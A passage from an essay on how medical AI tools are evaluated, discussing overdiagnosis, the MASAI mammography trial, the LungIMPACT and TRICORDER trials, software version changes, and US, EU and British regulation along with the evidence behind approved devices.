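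The hospital may never notice that some of the tumours the algorithm finds would have stayed harmless. Suppose surgeons operate on 100 of the people the algorithm flags and find a tumour in every one. The algorithm seems to have been right 100 times, even if 40 of the tumours would never have caused harm, because once a surgeon removes a tumour, nobody can see what it would have done. If researchers gave the algorithm to a randomly chosen half of a group of hospitals, those hospitals would perform more operations than the others but have no fewer deaths.

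Véliz and colleagues are right that none of Durán and Jongsma's reliability indicators would reliably detect overtreatment, but they go too far in saying that only a trial would. In South Korea, doctors diagnosed about 15 times as much thyroid cancer in 2011 as in 1993, after ultrasound screening became common, while deaths from the disease hardly changed. Ahn, Kim and Welch inferred in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014 that most of the extra diagnoses were unnecessary. They didn't need a trial because the effect was so large. A hospital would find modest overtreatment much harder to detect without one.

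### The MASAI mammography trial

The largest completed trial of AI in breast screening is MASAI, in Sweden, where two radiologists read every mammogram in standard screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to reading with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, two read those scored 10, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

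The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. These are cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

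The researchers had set a margin of 20%, so AI would pass if the data ruled out a larger increase in interval cancers. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. AI passed, since 1.18 is below 1.20, but the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. The clearest benefit was to the radiologists, whose reading work fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

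The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant but is harder to interpret. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for those without it. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4+1.55} \approx 80.5\% \qquad \frac{5.0}{5.0+1.76} \approx 74\%$$

AI support therefore found 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers per 1,000, or about 0.6 at the optimistic end of the 95% interval. The remaining extra cancers raise the sensitivity whether or not they would ever have caused harm. Most could be cancers that would have caused trouble years later, which screening is meant to find, or most could be harmless, in which case finding them led to overtreatment.

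*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, favours the first explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. Invasive cancers are more likely to matter than those confined to the milk ducts, but a slow, harmless cancer would also be small and wouldn't have spread. Later screening rounds could help settle the question, since radiologists should find fewer cancers then if AI has already found them early. MASAI covered only one round, in one country, and didn't record ethnicity, as AJMC notes. A larger trial in England is set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

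MASAI is still good evidence for London's view. It tested an opaque program on real patients, compared it with standard care, and showed that one radiologist could safely replace two for most mammograms, at least by the trial's own margin. The result applies to the whole arrangement, including the rule that sends mammograms with a score of 10 to two radiologists, so it would not support using the software without a radiologist.

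### Accurate software that didn't help

In the LungIMPACT trial, the qXR software checked chest X-rays requested by British GPs for signs of lung cancer. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* reports that earlier tests had found it had high sensitivity and specificity. On randomly chosen days, it moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, by Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, analysed 93,326 X-rays and found no significant benefit. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without prioritisation. For the 558 people who had lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 days without. Prioritisation did not lead to earlier treatment, and cancer stages were similar with and without it.

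As intended, the software cut the median wait for a radiologist's X-ray report from 47 hours to 34, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. But 13 hours is only about 1% of 46 days, and no test of the software's accuracy could have revealed that patients spent nearly all the rest of that time waiting for other things.

Radiologists could use qXR's findings on all days of the trial and only the order of the queue varied, so the trial doesn't show that qXR is useless. qXR's findings differed from the radiologists' reports on 28,261 X-rays, and expert reviewers found something that needed action in 6,750 of them. Woznitza and colleagues advise hospitals not to use AI to reorder the queue in this setting, and want further research on AI's direct effects.

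A tool can also fail because doctors hardly use it. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 British GP practices to receive an AI stethoscope or continue as usual. The stethoscope had regulatory approval for detecting signs of three heart conditions. After a year, the practices with the stethoscope had diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% interval 0.86 to 1.02). They had about 702,000 registered patients but recorded only 12,725 examinations with it. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, one of the researchers explains that some practices used the stethoscope less over time because it added steps to appointments and fitted badly with the record system.

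Patients whom doctors examined with the stethoscope were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients in the other practices. This could be a real benefit, but StatsChat (2026) points out that the evidence is no longer randomised and depends on how well the researchers matched the patients. A GP is more likely to use the stethoscope when a patient is breathless, and breathless patients are more likely to have heart failure anyway. Adjusting for recorded differences may not remove that bias.

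Opacity explains neither result, since a readable model with the same outputs would have left lung patients waiting just as long and been just as hard for GPs to fit into an appointment. A good result can also depend on what accompanies the software. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* describes a trial in which a program that searched records for signs of dementia didn't increase diagnoses by itself (10.3%, against 12.4% with usual care), but combining it with a patient questionnaire raised the figure to 15.4%. Some of these tools do help doctors find disease. The same review reports that AI readings of heart tracings raised diagnoses of weak heart pumping from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients.

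### When the software changes after the trial

Aspirin is the same molecule it was a century ago, but medical AI software can change after it has been tested. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara, and the manufacturer has since released version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the two versions on Norwegian mammograms. The new version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the old one. For interval cancers the figures were almost equal, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The new version looks at least as good, but the MASAI results come from the old one.

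Drug regulators have a similar problem when another company starts making an old drug. They usually don't ask for new trials in patients. The company has to show that its tablets produce nearly the same amount of the drug in the blood as the original, typically within limits of 80% to 125%. That is enough because pharmacology gives good reason to expect the same molecule at the same concentration to have the same effect. Neural networks have no equivalent measurement. Two versions can have the same error rate but be wrong about different patients, and doctors may agree with the new version more or less often than they did with the old one.

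The contrast with drugs is only partial, however. An antibiotic's molecule stays the same, but bacteria become resistant to it, so doctors have to keep checking that it still works. And a hospital can keep using the version of a program that a trial tested, though it would then miss later improvements and might have to give up that version when the vendor stops supporting it.

### What regulators ask for

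The FDA approves a new drug only if well-controlled investigations provide "substantial evidence" that it works. Most AI devices reach the US market by an easier route, called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker of a sepsis alert could therefore get clearance by showing that its test figures match those of an earlier alert, without showing that patients do better. FDA draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that makers of AI devices describe their training and test data and report performance for subgroups of patients.

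Manufacturers can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA for planned changes, and the FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This is a reasonable way to deal with new versions like Transpara's, but the tests will usually measure accuracy rather than the effect on patients.

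US law comes closest to requiring an explanation in its rules on clinical decision support. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors doesn't count as a medical device. One condition is that the doctor must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but the review condition is part of the statute. The invented hospital's network would fail that condition, because Adeyemi can't review the basis for the 31%. A readable model might meet it, although FDA guidance from 2022 treated sepsis alarms as devices. Oddly, a readable program that qualified for the exemption could reach doctors without the FDA checking its accuracy.

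The European Union's Medical Device Regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. An independent body must assess this software, and the manufacturer must provide clinical evidence, manage risks and monitor the product after sale. For most software, the evidence doesn't have to include a randomised trial, and the regulation doesn't require an explanation of each output.

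The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Manufacturers must control the quality of their data, keep logs, provide for human oversight and make a system transparent enough for users to interpret its output. The Act doesn't specify whether this transparency requires a readable model or only good instructions. It also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for a separate list of uses, which includes emergency triage and excludes most medical devices. An emergency patient placed too low in the queue could therefore have a stronger claim to an explanation than a patient with a misread scan. None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

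In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) still applies 2002 regulations based on older EU law. Under these, the makers of some low-risk software can declare its compliance themselves. The MHRA also accepts many products with EU approval. qXR had such approval, and some NHS trusts were already using it routinely when researchers planned the LungIMPACT trial, according to its ISRCTN registration. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents.

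The MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published joint principles on transparency in 2024. The agencies want users to know a device's purpose, how its makers developed it, how well it performs and, "when available", its logic. With that qualifier, they accept that for some devices nobody can supply the logic.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of outputs | Not for approval, but needed for the decision-support exemption | Outputs that users can interpret, once the AI Act's duties apply | Only as guidance |
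| Performance evidence | Yes, often by comparison with an existing device | Yes, through a clinical evaluation | Yes, though makers of low-risk software assess it themselves |
| Risk management | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring after sale | Incident reports, with more for some devices | Yes, under a written plan | Yes, with stricter rules since 2025 |

All three jurisdictions thus rely mainly on performance and the kind of risk management that ISO 14971 describes. Their rules are closer to the safety engineers' approach than to Rudin's demand for readable models.

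### How much evidence approved devices had

The rules allow limited evidence, and many devices have reached the market with it. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu, James Zou and others examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices. The summaries for 126 devices described only retrospective studies, which use existing data. The summaries for 93 reported no evaluation at more than one site, although a model can easily lose accuracy at another hospital.

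*Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024), by Chouffani El Fassi and others, covered 521 devices and included a search for published studies. It found no clinical validation for 226 of them (43%) and a randomised trial for only 22 (4%). In Europe, van Leeuwen and others found in 2021 that 64 of 100 approved AI products for radiology had no peer-reviewed evidence of effectiveness. The proportion with such evidence was higher in a later count by Antonissen and others, at about two-thirds of 173 products.

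These counts probably underestimate what manufacturers know, because regulators can see confidential data that never appear in a summary or a journal. But neither a hospital nor Adeyemi can check those data. Not every device needs a trial. A program that measures the size of the heart on a scan can do its job if it measures accurately, and a doctor can often check the result herself. A trial is much more important for a sepsis alert, which is useful only if it changes what staff do in time to help. But Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* that developers have put few such models into clinical use and measured their effect on care. London's comparison with drugs therefore supports trusting a black box that has been through a good trial, but most approved devices haven't.
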